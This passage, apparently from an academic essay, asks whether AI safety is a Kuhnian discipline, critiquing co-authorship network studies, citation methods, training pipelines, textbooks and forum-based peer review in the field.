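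All of this concerns what the field ought to be and assumes that the field exists. In a note, they define a discipline as any "recognizably cohesive community of researchers engaged in inquiry into a subject matter" and take it to be clear that AI safety is one. This definition requires a cohesive group and not just a shared topic, but it does not require members to have similar training, to have learned from the same solved problems or to judge results alike. A discipline in this sense could be a Kuhnian community or a connected group without a shared matrix. The Safety Conception requires even less, since it sorts projects by their aim. Under it, an economist and a mathematician who had never read each other's work could both be doing AI safety.

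Their evidence about how people use the label is more informative. They distinguish the manifest concept of AI safety, which people think they are applying, from the operative concept, which determines how they apply it. Many researchers would probably endorse the broad definition if asked, yet researchers and organizations often treat work on bias or privacy as marginal to AI safety or outside it. Even the Wikipedia entry begins with harmful consequences in general, then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risks.

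This gap counts against treating agreement on the broad definition as a shared commitment, because that definition does not guide how people use the label. They might still have other shared commitments. People who consistently apply the Catastrophic Conception, for example, might form a community that describes its field too broadly. However, Harding and Kirk-Giannini find two competing ways of narrowing the label. One excludes research because of the harm it addresses and the other because of the method it uses, so each can exclude work that the other admits. If both are in use, people who accept the same definition will disagree about which work belongs.

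The two authors selected the papers, websites and mission statements they use as evidence, and some of these are open to interpretation. When the AI researcher Richard Ngo writes about "AGI safety", they take him to mean AI safety as a whole, although he could mean a specialty within it. They also read a proposal to borrow from safety engineering as a claim about what constitutes the field. Such cases can show that people use the label inconsistently, but not how many do so. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli describe a different trend. They start from the meaning of "safety" in safety science and argue that the word, particularly as applied to AI, has spread to less severe harms and to new kinds of harm. Some groups may well have narrowed the term while others stretched it, as one would expect if no single community controlled its use.

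The argument that the Safety Conception would reduce harm also depends on a common way to compare harms, which the definition cannot supply. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the community to rank all projects by how much harm each is expected to prevent. Researchers would then have to compare, say, a measured reduction in discriminatory lending with a small and disputed reduction in the chance of human extinction. People who share only the aim of preventing harm could disagree about almost every such comparison.

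## Publication networks: who works with whom

Kuhn identifies a group before asking what its members believe, and publication records are the easiest evidence to collect for identifying one. A co-authorship network is a graph in which each point is a researcher and a link joins any two people who have written a paper together. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe write one paper, and Chloe and Dev write another. The network has four points and four links, three from the first paper and one from the second. Ana and Dev have not written a paper together, but they are two steps apart, through Chloe. In a larger network, an analyst can look for clusters of people who mostly write with one another and for the people who connect those clusters.

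Co-authorship is a reasonable stand-in for informal contact, though Kuhn did not include it among the four kinds of trace he proposed. It misses people who talk every day but publish alone, which matters in a field where researchers argue largely in online forums. It also exaggerates contact in large teams. A paper with *n* authors creates *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, so ten authors create 45 links and a hundred create 4,950, even if many of the hundred have never spoken.

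### The line between safety and ethics

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2026) uses a co-authorship network to test whether AI safety researchers work apart from researchers in AI ethics, who study fairness, accountability, transparency and the social harms of AI. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conference venues. Nine of the venues cover machine learning or language processing in general, and three specialize in ethics, fairness or security. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard those that were not mainly about either field. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

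The researchers scored each paper by the share of its safety and ethics keywords that were safety keywords. A paper scoring 1 was "pure" safety, one scoring 0 was pure ethics, and anything in between was mixed. They found 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. They scored each author the same way, across all of that author's papers. For the author network they dropped everyone with only one paper, which left 4,564 people: 1,233 pure safety authors, 1,003 pure ethics authors and 2,328 mixed authors.

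Their main result concerns homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group. In the author network it was 83.1%. Of the links that involved a safety researcher, 73.5% went to another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics researchers was 68.2%. Roytburg and Miller also built a network linking papers that shared an author, where homophily was 71.2%. They concluded that the division between the two fields is a structural fact about who works with whom.

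Some of this separation comes from how authors are labelled. A pure safety author has written only pure safety papers, and a pure ethics author has written only pure ethics papers. No paper can be both, so the two cannot be co-authors, whatever they think of each other's work. A network made up only of pure authors would have a homophily of 100% by definition.

Every link across the line therefore needs a mixed author, and mixed authors make up 51% of the network. Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they counted these people, but their figures suggest an answer. Suppose they put every author on one side or the other, and let *x* be the number of links between the sides. If 73.5% of safety researchers' links stay on their side, there are about 2.77*x* links within safety. If 68.2% of ethics researchers' links stay on theirs, there are about 2.14*x* within ethics. The overall homophily would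 then be

$$\frac{2.77x + 2.14x}{2.77x + 2.14x + x} \approx 0.831,$$

which is the published figure. The same relation holds, to within rounding, for the other nine sets of homophily figures in their article. So they almost certainly assigned each mixed author to a side, presumably the one where that author had published more. This also means that the 83.1% does not support their claim that over four in five collaborations join people who are "exclusively focused" on one field, because about half the people in the network were not.

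Assigning mixed authors to a side reduces the problem with the labels but does not remove it. Suppose every author writes two papers, each with a different colleague, and a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics. An author whose papers are both on one topic gets that label, and a separate coin toss for each author settles ties. If two co-authors' joint paper is about safety, each has a 75% chance of a safety label, because half the time their other paper is also about safety, and half of the ties go that way. Their labels match with probability (3/4)² + (1/4)², or 62.5%, whereas one would expect 50% from people with no preference for their own side. If the two write both papers together and a fixed rule settles ties, their labels always match.

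Roytburg and Miller compared their results with chance using two null models, which are artificial versions of the network that lack the pattern under study. They made one by shuffling the safety and ethics labels among authors, and the other by rewiring the links at random without changing how many each author had. Homophily was significantly higher in the real network than in either model. However, both models break the connection between an author's label and the papers that produced it. In the coin-toss example, shuffling the labels would give a homophily of about 50%, so the real figure of 62.5% would wrongly suggest that authors preferred to work with others who shared their label. A better test would label each pair of co-authors using only the papers they did not write together, which gives the correct figure of 50% in the example.

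The number of mixed authors is more informative than the homophily figure. Of the authors with two or more papers, 51% were mixed, meaning they had worked on both sides or on a paper that combined them. If authors did not specialize at all, that share would be at least 59%, because two papers picked at random from the corpus have about a 41% chance of both being pure safety or both being pure ethics. So authors do specialize, but about half still count as mixed. Some of them may only have used the other field's vocabulary, since the scores depend on keywords, and a paper about "interpretability" (a safety keyword) may well mention "transparency" (an ethics keyword).

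Roytburg and Miller also argue that the two fields depend on a few people to connect them. They traced the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors and counted how many ran through the authors with the most links. Their abstract attributes over 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of papers, but the figures in the article are for authors:

| Shortest safety–ethics paths that run through | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
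|---|---|---|---|
| The top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| The top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels, the top 5% of authors were still on 86.4% of the paths. In a network with a few very prolific authors, short paths between almost any two groups run through those authors, so the concentration has little to do with safety and ethics. The claim that the connection is fragile has the same problem. When they removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of paths through the top 1% fell to zero, but it also fell to zero in both null models.

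They have somewhat better evidence that the two groups are distant from each other. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% in a network with random labels. The figure is 23.6% for pairs of safety authors but only 15.0% for pairs of ethics authors. By this measure, an ethics researcher is on average slightly closer to safety researchers than to other ethics researchers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of two compact, separate communities.

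A deeper problem with using this study to find a Kuhnian community is that Roytburg and Miller reversed Kuhn's order, sorting people by subject first and then examining their contacts. With the same data, one could instead use an algorithm to find clusters from the links alone, and then check whether they match safety and ethics, particular techniques, or simply universities and companies.

### Shared topics, different work

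A separate question is whether researchers in the two fields study the same things. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,775 AI ethics papers with 1,780 AI safety papers. The ethics papers are the complete proceedings of the two main AI ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to AI safety, so they took the safety papers from an earlier review and from the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

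They drew up a list of the risks that each field discusses and the remedies it proposes, and one of them assigned up to three categories from each list to every paper after reading its title and abstract. Many categories turned out to apply in both fields. Both literatures cover opaque models, badly designed benchmarks, weak governance, poor documentation of training data, and malicious use. Both also include work on how to learn what people value and build it into a system. But researchers in the two fields usually ask different questions about these subjects:

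| Shared topic | Typical question in AI ethics | Typical question in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque models | Can a person affected by an automated decision get a useful explanation? | Can researchers trace a model's internal computations well enough to monitor or control it? |
| Benchmarks | Do the tests capture fairness and equitable outcomes? | Do the tests detect poor performance, misuse and uncontrollable capabilities? |
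| Models that anyone can download | Who is accountable for harm? | How can developers prevent misuse? |
| Data that change after training | Does the system stay fair? | Does the system keep working? |

Other subjects belong almost entirely to one side. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found work on participatory design and on people's recourse against automated decisions only in the ethics papers. They found that most work on mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, appeared only in the safety papers, as did work on whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer.

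They also looked for papers that seriously discuss the other field and found only 91. Of these, 59 try to connect the two fields' problems in depth and 32 reject the other field's approach. About 30% of the papers in each group deal with moral reasoning, compared with about 10% of the papers that keep to their own field. None of the 91 deals with making models robust to attack or error, the subject of about 20% of the papers that keep to their own field. So the two fields engage with each other mainly on whose values an AI system should serve, and rarely on techniques, where they are more likely to find a common exemplar.

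How much the fields overlap also depends on how one defines them. *AI safety* (2020), a bibliometric survey of publications from 1985 to 2019, includes AI ethics, AI policy and fairness among the areas of AI safety. A researcher using that definition would not find a boundary between safety and ethics, because ethics would be part of the field.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a broad search in an earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025). In November 2023 they searched two databases for work on AI or machine learning that contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers through citations from well-known work, then screened the results and kept the 383 papers motivated partly by the need for safe AI. The most common risk in these papers was noise and outliers (mislabeled or unusual data that make a model less accurate). The terms in the titles and abstracts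 formed four clusters: human and social concerns, safe reinforcement learning (training an agent by trial and error without letting it do damage), supervised learning (training on labeled examples), and attacks on models and defenses against them.

The two authors concluded that AI safety continues a long tradition of engineering safety and should welcome people who do not worry about human extinction. This is a reasonable case for a broad label, but it weakens the case for a single community. Someone who makes a classifier less sensitive to mislabeled images already has colleagues, conferences and standards in machine learning, and may never have read anything about systems that escape human control. A search for "robust" will put this person's papers in the same corpus as philosophers' papers about superintelligence.

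### Cohesion inside a chosen canon

A smaller study takes the opposite approach to selection. In 2026, Anna Thieser and a fellow doctoral student in social science at Columbia University mapped co-authorship in a corpus they assembled by hand to represent what people in AI safety regard as the canon. They started from landmark papers, followed discussions on X, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and checked their choices against four reading lists, including a Harvard syllabus and a textbook's references. The corpus contains 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions.

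More than 95% of the authors belong to one connected component, meaning that co-authorship links connect any of them to any other, directly or through other authors. Connection is a much weaker property than density, though the students took it as a sign of a densely connected community. The corpus has about nine distinct authors for every paper, and a paper with thirty authors joins the component when one of them has also co-written another paper in it, even if the other 29 know nobody outside their team.

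The students also measured betweenness centrality, which is higher for people who lie on many of the shortest paths between others. Fewer than 10% of the authors had different affiliations on different papers, but they made up more than 60% of the top quarter for betweenness. Most had moved between universities and companies in mid-career. The students concluded that such people keep the field connected.

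This is plausible, but here too the method produces part of the result. If someone has only one paper, their co-authors are all linked to one another through it, so no shortest path between other people runs through that person, and their betweenness is zero. Someone with one paper also can't have different affiliations on different papers. Both measures therefore select people who have published repeatedly. Testing whether moving between sectors matters in itself would require comparing the movers with other authors who have the same number of papers.

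Among institutions, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers in the corpus, but elite universities were the most central in the network. The students measured assortativity, which corrects homophily for chance. It equals 1 if every link joins two institutions of the same type, such as two companies, and 0 if such links are as common as chance would produce. They got 0.087, so institutions of different types work together almost as often as they would if type made no difference. Roytburg and Miller's 83.1% is about 0.66 on this scale, and the coin-toss example is 0.25.

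When the students asked for comments, people in the field objected that 200 papers were too few. One pointed out that a single training program, MATS, had contributed to about 185 papers, and estimated that adding the work of similar programs would bring the total to between 400 and 500. Omitting this work could also distort the picture of universities' role, because these programs draw mentors from universities and companies, and participants may list a university affiliation for work done elsewhere. Another commenter objected that the reading lists reflected a few people's views of what counts. Thieser agreed that any such sample reflects someone's opinions and asked for names that would balance it.

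Building a corpus from reading lists has an advantage for Kuhn's purposes, because a shared literature is one of his marks of a community. But the people who read the papers on a list may not be the people who wrote them. Many of the 1,815 authors may have contributed to one large machine-learning paper that safety researchers later adopted as important. A study of readers would have to start with the people who use the lists.

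One network study describes a schism and the other a connected field, but they measure different things. Roytburg and Miller separated two subjects and measured how often links cross between them. The Columbia students chose a canon and checked whether its authors are connected. Both findings could be true of the same people, because two groups with almost no contact still form one component if a single person has written with members of each. The Columbia corpus could not show a split between safety and ethics unless the reading lists included both sides. Roytburg and Miller's labels put everyone who works on safety in one category, so they cannot show a split within safety.

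Neither study was designed to detect whether AI safety is divided into rival schools. A mathematician who studies idealized agents and an engineer who tests chatbots would both count as safety authors in Roytburg and Miller's network, and might both count as academics in the Columbia network. An analyst looking for schools would need to label people by method or find clusters without using labels, and should include forum posts, since leaving them out would omit much of the theoretical work.

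### Galison's trading zone

The Columbia students interpret their network as a trading zone. The historian of physics Peter Galison introduced this term to explain how theorists, experimenters and instrument makers in twentieth-century physics could work together despite their different skills and standards. He took the idea from anthropology, where it describes how two peoples can trade, and develop a simplified language for doing so, even if they disagree about what the goods are for and what they mean. Galison thought that scientists from different traditions do something similar when they agree on how to use a measurement without agreeing on the theory behind it.

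The idea of a trading zone rivals Kuhn's account, in which shared exemplars hold a research community together. People in a trading zone need to agree only on what they exchange. Suppose a company gives a university group access to a model, and the group develops a test for deceptive answers. The company wants to know whether it can release the model, while the academics want to know how deception arises in neural networks. They can write a paper together even if they disagree about whether the test solves any problem beyond the one it was built for.

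*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a conference paper from August 2026 that appears to belong to the same project, develops this interpretation. It describes AI safety as a space between fields where universities, AI companies, non-profits and governments collaborate and exchange resources. It combines the network analysis with studies of technical experiments and job advertisements, and argues that the field's ambiguities are productive rather than signs of immaturity. If that is right, people who call AI safety "pre-paradigmatic" are expecting a shared paradigm that the field doesn't need, because a trading zone can last for decades while each group in it keeps its own paradigm.

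The co-authorship data give the trading-zone interpretation only limited support, because the network groups researchers by type of institution, whereas Galison's traders differ in how they do research and what they accept as a result. A machine-learning researcher at a university and one at a company may have had the same doctoral supervisor and learned from the same problems. If one of them changes jobs, the move connects two institutions but not two ways of doing research. The many moves between universities and companies therefore fit a single community spread over two kinds of employer at least as well. Supporting the trading-zone interpretation would require evidence that collaborators judge results by different standards, which the study of technical experiments is more likely to provide than the network is.

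The same problem affects any attempt to infer shared commitments from collaboration. Specialists often write papers together because each can do something the other can't, and neither has to accept the other's view of why the work matters. A lack of collaboration doesn't show that commitments differ, either. Researchers at rival AI companies may have learned from the same exemplars and agree completely about what counts as a good result, yet never write together because their employers compete. The Columbia students found that the big companies' research was relatively insular, but competition could explain this without any intellectual division.

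### What citations would add

Citations come closer to showing what people have read. The simplest method is to count how often papers from one group cite papers from another. A second method, co-citation analysis, links two earlier works whenever a later paper cites both. If hundreds of papers cite the same two works, the researchers citing them probably regard them as part of one literature. *Mapping the Intellectual Structure of Social Network Research* (2025) uses this method on three journals about networks to identify their foundational works and main themes. Applying it to AI safety could show which earlier results researchers build on, including researchers who have never worked together.

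Combining citations with co-authorship would be better still. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) did this for countries. It used three decades of publications to compare collaboration and citation links with what chance would produce, and found that the United States and China had long diverged on both. A similar study of AI safety could find groups that cite each other without collaborating, as competitors in one specialty might, or groups that collaborate while citing different literatures, as expected in a trading zone.

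Both teams that mapped co-authorship considered using citations and decided against it. Roytburg and Miller thought citations were a noisy and imperfect sign of a work's reception. Thieser and her colleague could not find a convincing way to adjust citation counts for a paper's age in such a fast-moving field. They also found citations harder to interpret than co-authorship, since people cite work to attack it as well as to build on it. These are real difficulties, but citations that attack other work are also informative here, because Kuhn expected members of early schools to direct much of their writing at one another.

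No co-citation study of AI safety seems to have appeared. The nearest substitute is a count by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who had a language model read a sample of AI ethics and AI safety papers in full and record whether each refers to the other field. About 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mention the other field. The model also rated how far each paper engages with the other field and combines the two fields' ideas, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used these ratings to classify 95.4% of all the papers as "disengaged".

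That label overstates the finding. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but a paper received the label if it scored low on both ratings. A researcher who leaves AI ethics out of a paper about noisy training data is not refusing anything. Most papers in any specialty ignore neighboring specialties, and we cannot tell whether 75% and 60% are high without a comparison, such as how often papers in two neighboring branches of machine learning refer to each other. The ratings were also hard to make. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh rated 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 only after they had read the model's reasons and changed some of their own ratings.

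Counting references between safety and ethics would not show whether safety researchers share a literature among themselves. To find out, one could compare what theorists of idealized agents cite with what people who train language models cite. Both groups might well cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda that Dario Amodei and five colleagues published in 2016, but it is mainly a list of open problems. If both groups cited only that kind of work in common, they would share a statement of what needs solving but no example of a solution.

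## Fieldwork and institutions: how researchers are trained and where work is judged

Network analysts work from finished papers, so they see only researchers who have already been recruited and trained. Kuhn's other social markers appear earlier in a career: education, entry into the profession, a common literature and how members communicate. To study these, an observer has to read the forums, look at how programs choose people and ask newcomers what drew them in.

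### One epistemic community?

The best-known attempt is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and three colleagues published in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a 2024 special issue of the online journal First Monday. "Epistemic culture" is sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina's term for how a group produces and certifies knowledge, including what its members accept as evidence and who checks it. The team started in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, the charity of cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. They studied four places where people in AI safety develop and spread ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. A talk notice from Princeton CITP, the technology-policy center where they worked, presents the study alongside a sister project on how alignment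 researchers work.

Ahmed and her colleagues concluded that several overlapping communities had merged into one "AI safety epistemic community", meaning a group with clearly defined shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. Its members drew on effective altruism (a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers), longtermism (the view that the distant future matters enormously) and the study of risks to humanity's survival. Ahmed and her colleagues illustrate the community with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows debates on the forums, takes a job building language models and spends her spare time reading safety research on the same forums.

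This student has most of Kuhn's social markers of membership. She has entered the field by a recognizable route, read its literature and joined its conversations. But the story doesn't show which solved problems she learned from, or whether she would agree with another member about a new result. Of the four sites, only the research papers are an obvious place to look for evidence of either.

A shared sense of urgency cannot substitute for shared methods and referees. In an epidemic, vaccine chemists and people who model the disease's spread may feel the same urgency to save lives, but each group still has its own methods and referees. Urgency affects which problems people choose and how fast they publish. In Kuhn's terms it is a value, and different communities often share values.

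The study's starting point also affected what it could find. It began with grants from the Future Fund, which supported effective altruist and longtermist causes, so it reached people with those commitments first. In the podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), Ahmed told Hendrix that some recipients were computer science professors who used the money to take a semester off teaching and thought of it as just another grant. They were part of the funding network but not the culture. The team also deliberately left out AI ethics. Their evidence is therefore stronger for the existence of a close-knit group within AI safety than for the idea that everyone in AI safety belongs to it.

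The special issue also had an unusual review process. Its editors told Hendrix that the papers had been hard to publish, partly because earlier reviewers thought some of them too negative or too sweeping about the people they described. The editors disagreed, and the authors reviewed one another's papers. This is the sort of friendly review for which critics fault AI safety, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

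Later writers have described the community as more uniform than the study can show. *Whose Safety?* (2026) cites the study as evidence of a single community of alignment, interpretability, evaluation, control and governance researchers with shared methods, although people who draft regulations share few methods with people who trace a network's computations. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* defines the community more narrowly and associates its culture mainly with the technical problem of aligning AI. By 2025 Ahmed herself was speaking of an "epistemic monoculture", according to UC Santa Cruz's *Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025), a notice for one of her talks.

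Interviews with insiders give a more mixed picture. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts. Many thought the main threat was a takeover by misaligned AI, but opposition to such standard views was stronger than the interviewer had expected, and the field seemed more divided than an outsider might infer. In another podcast, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed described most of her own interviewees as very earnest but said that not all of them were effective altruists or longtermists. Even before the study, she had met people who wore the movement's merchandise but said they just liked the community. One would expect such remarks in a socially connected group without a shared matrix.

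*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports that since 2022 the field has responded to complaints that it was too homogeneous by taking in work on technical governance and the safety of whole systems. If so, its members now have even less reason to share methods.

### How people get in

Kuhn thought that members of a scientific specialty had unusually similar educations. People in AI safety were mostly educated in other fields. Ahmed told Overthink that they had typically studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. Any training specific to AI safety has to come after the degree or alongside it.

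Much of the training in AI safety comes from outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a parallel system in which young researchers can find training, money and readers without going through an academic department. One of the main training programs is the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program (MATS), which connects early-career researchers with mentors. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

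A program like this is closer than a reading group to the professional initiation Kuhn described, because trainees work on real problems beside someone who already knows how to work on them. But trainees learn their own mentor's problems, so if one mentor studies idealized agents and another tests language models, their trainees may learn different crafts even if they share a building and earn the same certificate. The field could therefore have a common route in and still contain several schools, each training its own successors. Comparing what trainees under different mentors read, build and count as a success could show whether this happens, but Ahmed's team did not make that comparison.

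Newcomers first meet career advisers and reading groups. The career site 80,000 Hours ranks causes by how important, tractable and neglected they are, and lists jobs under each cause. Ahmed thinks AI safety no longer counts as neglected, given how much money it now attracts.

Some of the sharpest criticism of this stage comes from inside the field. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that participants in reading groups may skim the texts and believe the conclusions without understanding the arguments. Others notice they are confused but believe the conclusions anyway.

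This deference would not have surprised Kuhn, who held that science students accept theories on the authority of teachers and textbooks. But a physics student who takes Newton's second law on trust then uses it to work out how a pendulum swings. Someone who comes to believe that an advanced AI system might escape human control has no similar exercise to do, at least until they join a technical program.

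*Now what why field builders need more skin in the game* also warns that newcomers sometimes reason that they can multiply their impact by recruiting two people like themselves. If everyone did this, nobody would be left to do the research. Scientific communities in Kuhn's sense train successors because they have work to pass on, but recruiters who have never done research can teach newcomers little beyond their own concern about AI.

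The same few donors pay for much of this system. Transformer reports that the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of powerful AI, and that donors close to effective altruism fund MATS and a similar program called ARENA. (The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.) In Kuhn's account, researchers gather around an achievement that impresses them. Newcomers to AI safety may also gather where the grants and mentors are, and this could also explain any agreement among them. Ahmed adds that the links can be hard to see. She told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had found forum posts in which people suggested playing down a project's connection to effective altruism.

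### What newcomers read

Ahmed lists three books as the canon of the growing community: Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. All three are by philosophers, who argue about what to worry about in humanity's future but don't explain how to run an experiment on a neural network.

Textbooks offer students more technical material. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, whose title joins safety and ethics, two subjects that many researchers keep apart. The French organization CeSIA has produced another textbook. Its chapter *AI Safety is Challenging* describes the field as "still pre-paradigmatic" because researchers disagree about the core problems, the main difficulties and the most likely route to disaster, with some expecting a takeover and others a gradual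 loss of control. Supporters of one research agenda often see little use in another, and alignment researchers particularly enjoy criticizing one another constructively.

The chapter's reading list is quite different from Ahmed's canon. It consists largely of papers, essays and forum posts, the newest from 2024. It includes technical results, but students encounter them mostly as warnings. One is a theorem about instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as power. The chapter notes that Alex Turner, the theorem's principal author, now considers it a poor way to think about the problem. Another is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model using people's ratings of its answers. Companies use it to make chatbots safer, but the chapter reports that researchers still dispute whether it helps overall,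 since it may create an illusion of alignment.

Either of these could have been an exemplar. But in each case, students learn that members of the field do not accept the result as a model for further work. In one case, those members include the researcher who produced it.

A smaller example comes closer to an ordinary scientific puzzle. Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that a GPT model behaved erratically when given the odd word "SolidGoldMagikarp". This happened because the word was in the text used to build the model's vocabulary but not in the text used to train the model. The result was surprising, and other researchers could check its cause. A physics textbook might have turned it into an exercise, but the chapter uses it to illustrate how many blind spots remain.

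Kuhn thought that a science passes on its current paradigm through textbooks. He contrasted the natural sciences, where students rely on textbooks until late in their training, with philosophy, history and the social sciences, where students also read classic works and recent research. These students therefore meet competing solutions that they must evaluate for themselves. By this test, CeSIA's chapter belongs to the second kind of education because it introduces students to a debate, even though it has the form of a textbook.

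In Kuhn's history, journals, societies and courses generally arrived with a field's first paradigm. In AI safety, people have set out to build them in advance, which is what "field-building" means. The existence of textbooks is therefore weak evidence that AI safety has a paradigm, although their absence would once have been some evidence that it lacked one. Angelou's third reason for calling the field pre-paradigmatic in 2022 was its shortage of institutions. That reason has weakened, but agreement within the field has not grown to match. Students who read that the field is "pre-paradigmatic" learn that disagreement is normal at this stage and may conclude that a paradigm is coming, which nobody has established.

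### Where researchers publish and who judges them

In 2021 AI safety had no independent conference. Dean, Gilbert and colleagues noted in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) that its researchers met at workshops attached to the big AI conferences and at talks hosted by particular labs, while researchers on fairness in machine learning already had their own conference. AI safety researchers can now publish in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference. Roytburg and Miller's article, which appeared in the second volume in July 2026, places the IASEAI community where safety, ethics and alignment meet. The conference is the kind of shared venue that Harding and Kirk-Giannini wanted, so it would be odd to count it as a sign that AI safety has become a separate specialty.

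Dean and colleagues also tried to say what AI safety researchers regard as good work. In their view, researchers in each subfield learn a particular taste in how to simplify problems from textbooks, advisers and journals. They thought AI safety researchers ask whether a system's designers have represented every possible human concern as something the system is uncertain about and can learn. They adapted this question from Stuart Russell, the founder of the Berkeley center where one of them worked. It describes the concerns of researchers on assistance games well, but it hardly applies to someone who tests whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice. The shared taste therefore seems to have belonged to one school.

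AI safety experimenters may share a craft. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociological study, analyzes a selection of technical experiments and identifies several ways in which researchers make speculative dangers tangible. These include small-scale versions of a danger, stress tests, and existence proofs, which show that a behavior can occur at all. If trainees learn to design new experiments by imitating particular old ones, those old ones are exemplars, and this would be some of the best available evidence for a Kuhnian specialty. However, the sociologists chose the experiments and devised the categories themselves. The study also finds that organizations advertising AI safety jobs have to describe the candidates they want while facing fundamental uncertainty about what the work is, whereas an employer in an established specialty can usually ask for a particular degree.

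Many alignment researchers publish first, or only, on the forum LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. According to Transformer, a job in alignment is not enough to join the Alignment Forum, and researchers have to earn significant trust from existing members, for example by posting a lot of excellent work on LessWrong. This is a fairly clear example of a group deciding for itself who belongs and whose work is good.

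The AI professor David Krueger collected the reasons that researchers outside universities give for avoiding the usual machine-learning venues. They say that everyone they want to talk to already works with them, that they don't know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they are too busy. Those who don't know how to write such papers have missed part of the usual initiation into machine learning, so they are unlikely to be simply machine-learning specialists working on safety.

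The main argument for this arrangement is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a very long time at the frontier of AI. Someone who expects human-level AI within two years may not want to spend part of that time polishing a manuscript. Ordinary peer review also works poorly, since overworked reviewers increasingly hand the job to chatbots. Machine-learning researchers in general now post papers online before a conference accepts them, so AI safety is less unusual in this respect than its critics suggest.

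The case against relying on insiders to judge work is that outsiders catch things they miss. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore mainstream venues and reinvent existing methods. Transformer also quotes a warning that most papers claiming to find scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims, come from a small, overlapping set of authors in one close-knit community. Their fears may lead them to over-interpret what they see, as researchers did decades ago when they thought they had taught language to apes. In a pilot study by Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, none of the ten alignment papers examined cited an independent check of its main claim. If these papers are typical, others have not filled the gap by checking the work afterwards.

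Kuhn thought a scientific community should be its own audience and judge, so insularity alone would not have troubled him. But he had in mind communities whose members agree on what counts as a solution and can therefore catch one another's mistakes without outside help. In a field where supporters of one research agenda see little use in another, a closed circle of readers may share a worry and a set of friends but lack a common standard for rejecting bad results.

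At the AI companies, people who are not scientists influence which research is published. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer a review process in which policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances rather than rigor, and researchers avoided projects they expected the company to block. These reviewers do not break Kuhn's rule against outside authority, since they don't judge whether a result is correct, but they influence which results others see. The published literature may therefore misrepresent what the company's researchers believe.

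### How many people?

Counts of the field's members range from Angelou's 400 people in 2022 to the Columbia students' 1,815 authors, depending on who qualifies. Roytburg and Miller's network has 1,233 pure safety authors, a figure that excludes people who write only on forums.

If each specialty has about a hundred members, Kuhn's rough figure, the lowest count would allow four specialties and the highest about eighteen, though size alone cannot show that they exist. Some working units could be smaller than Kuhn expected, about the size of an office, if Krueger's researchers mean it when they say that everyone they want to talk to already works with them.

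## Surveys and audits: do researchers share beliefs and standards?

Training, reading and contact can show which people form a group, but not whether they share a disciplinary matrix. Evidence about that comes from surveys of opinion, lists of research problems and audits of published papers. These measure different kinds of agreement. For example, two researchers can agree that advanced AI is dangerous and that a certain problem is urgent, but disagree about whether anyone has solved it.

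### Agreement about the danger

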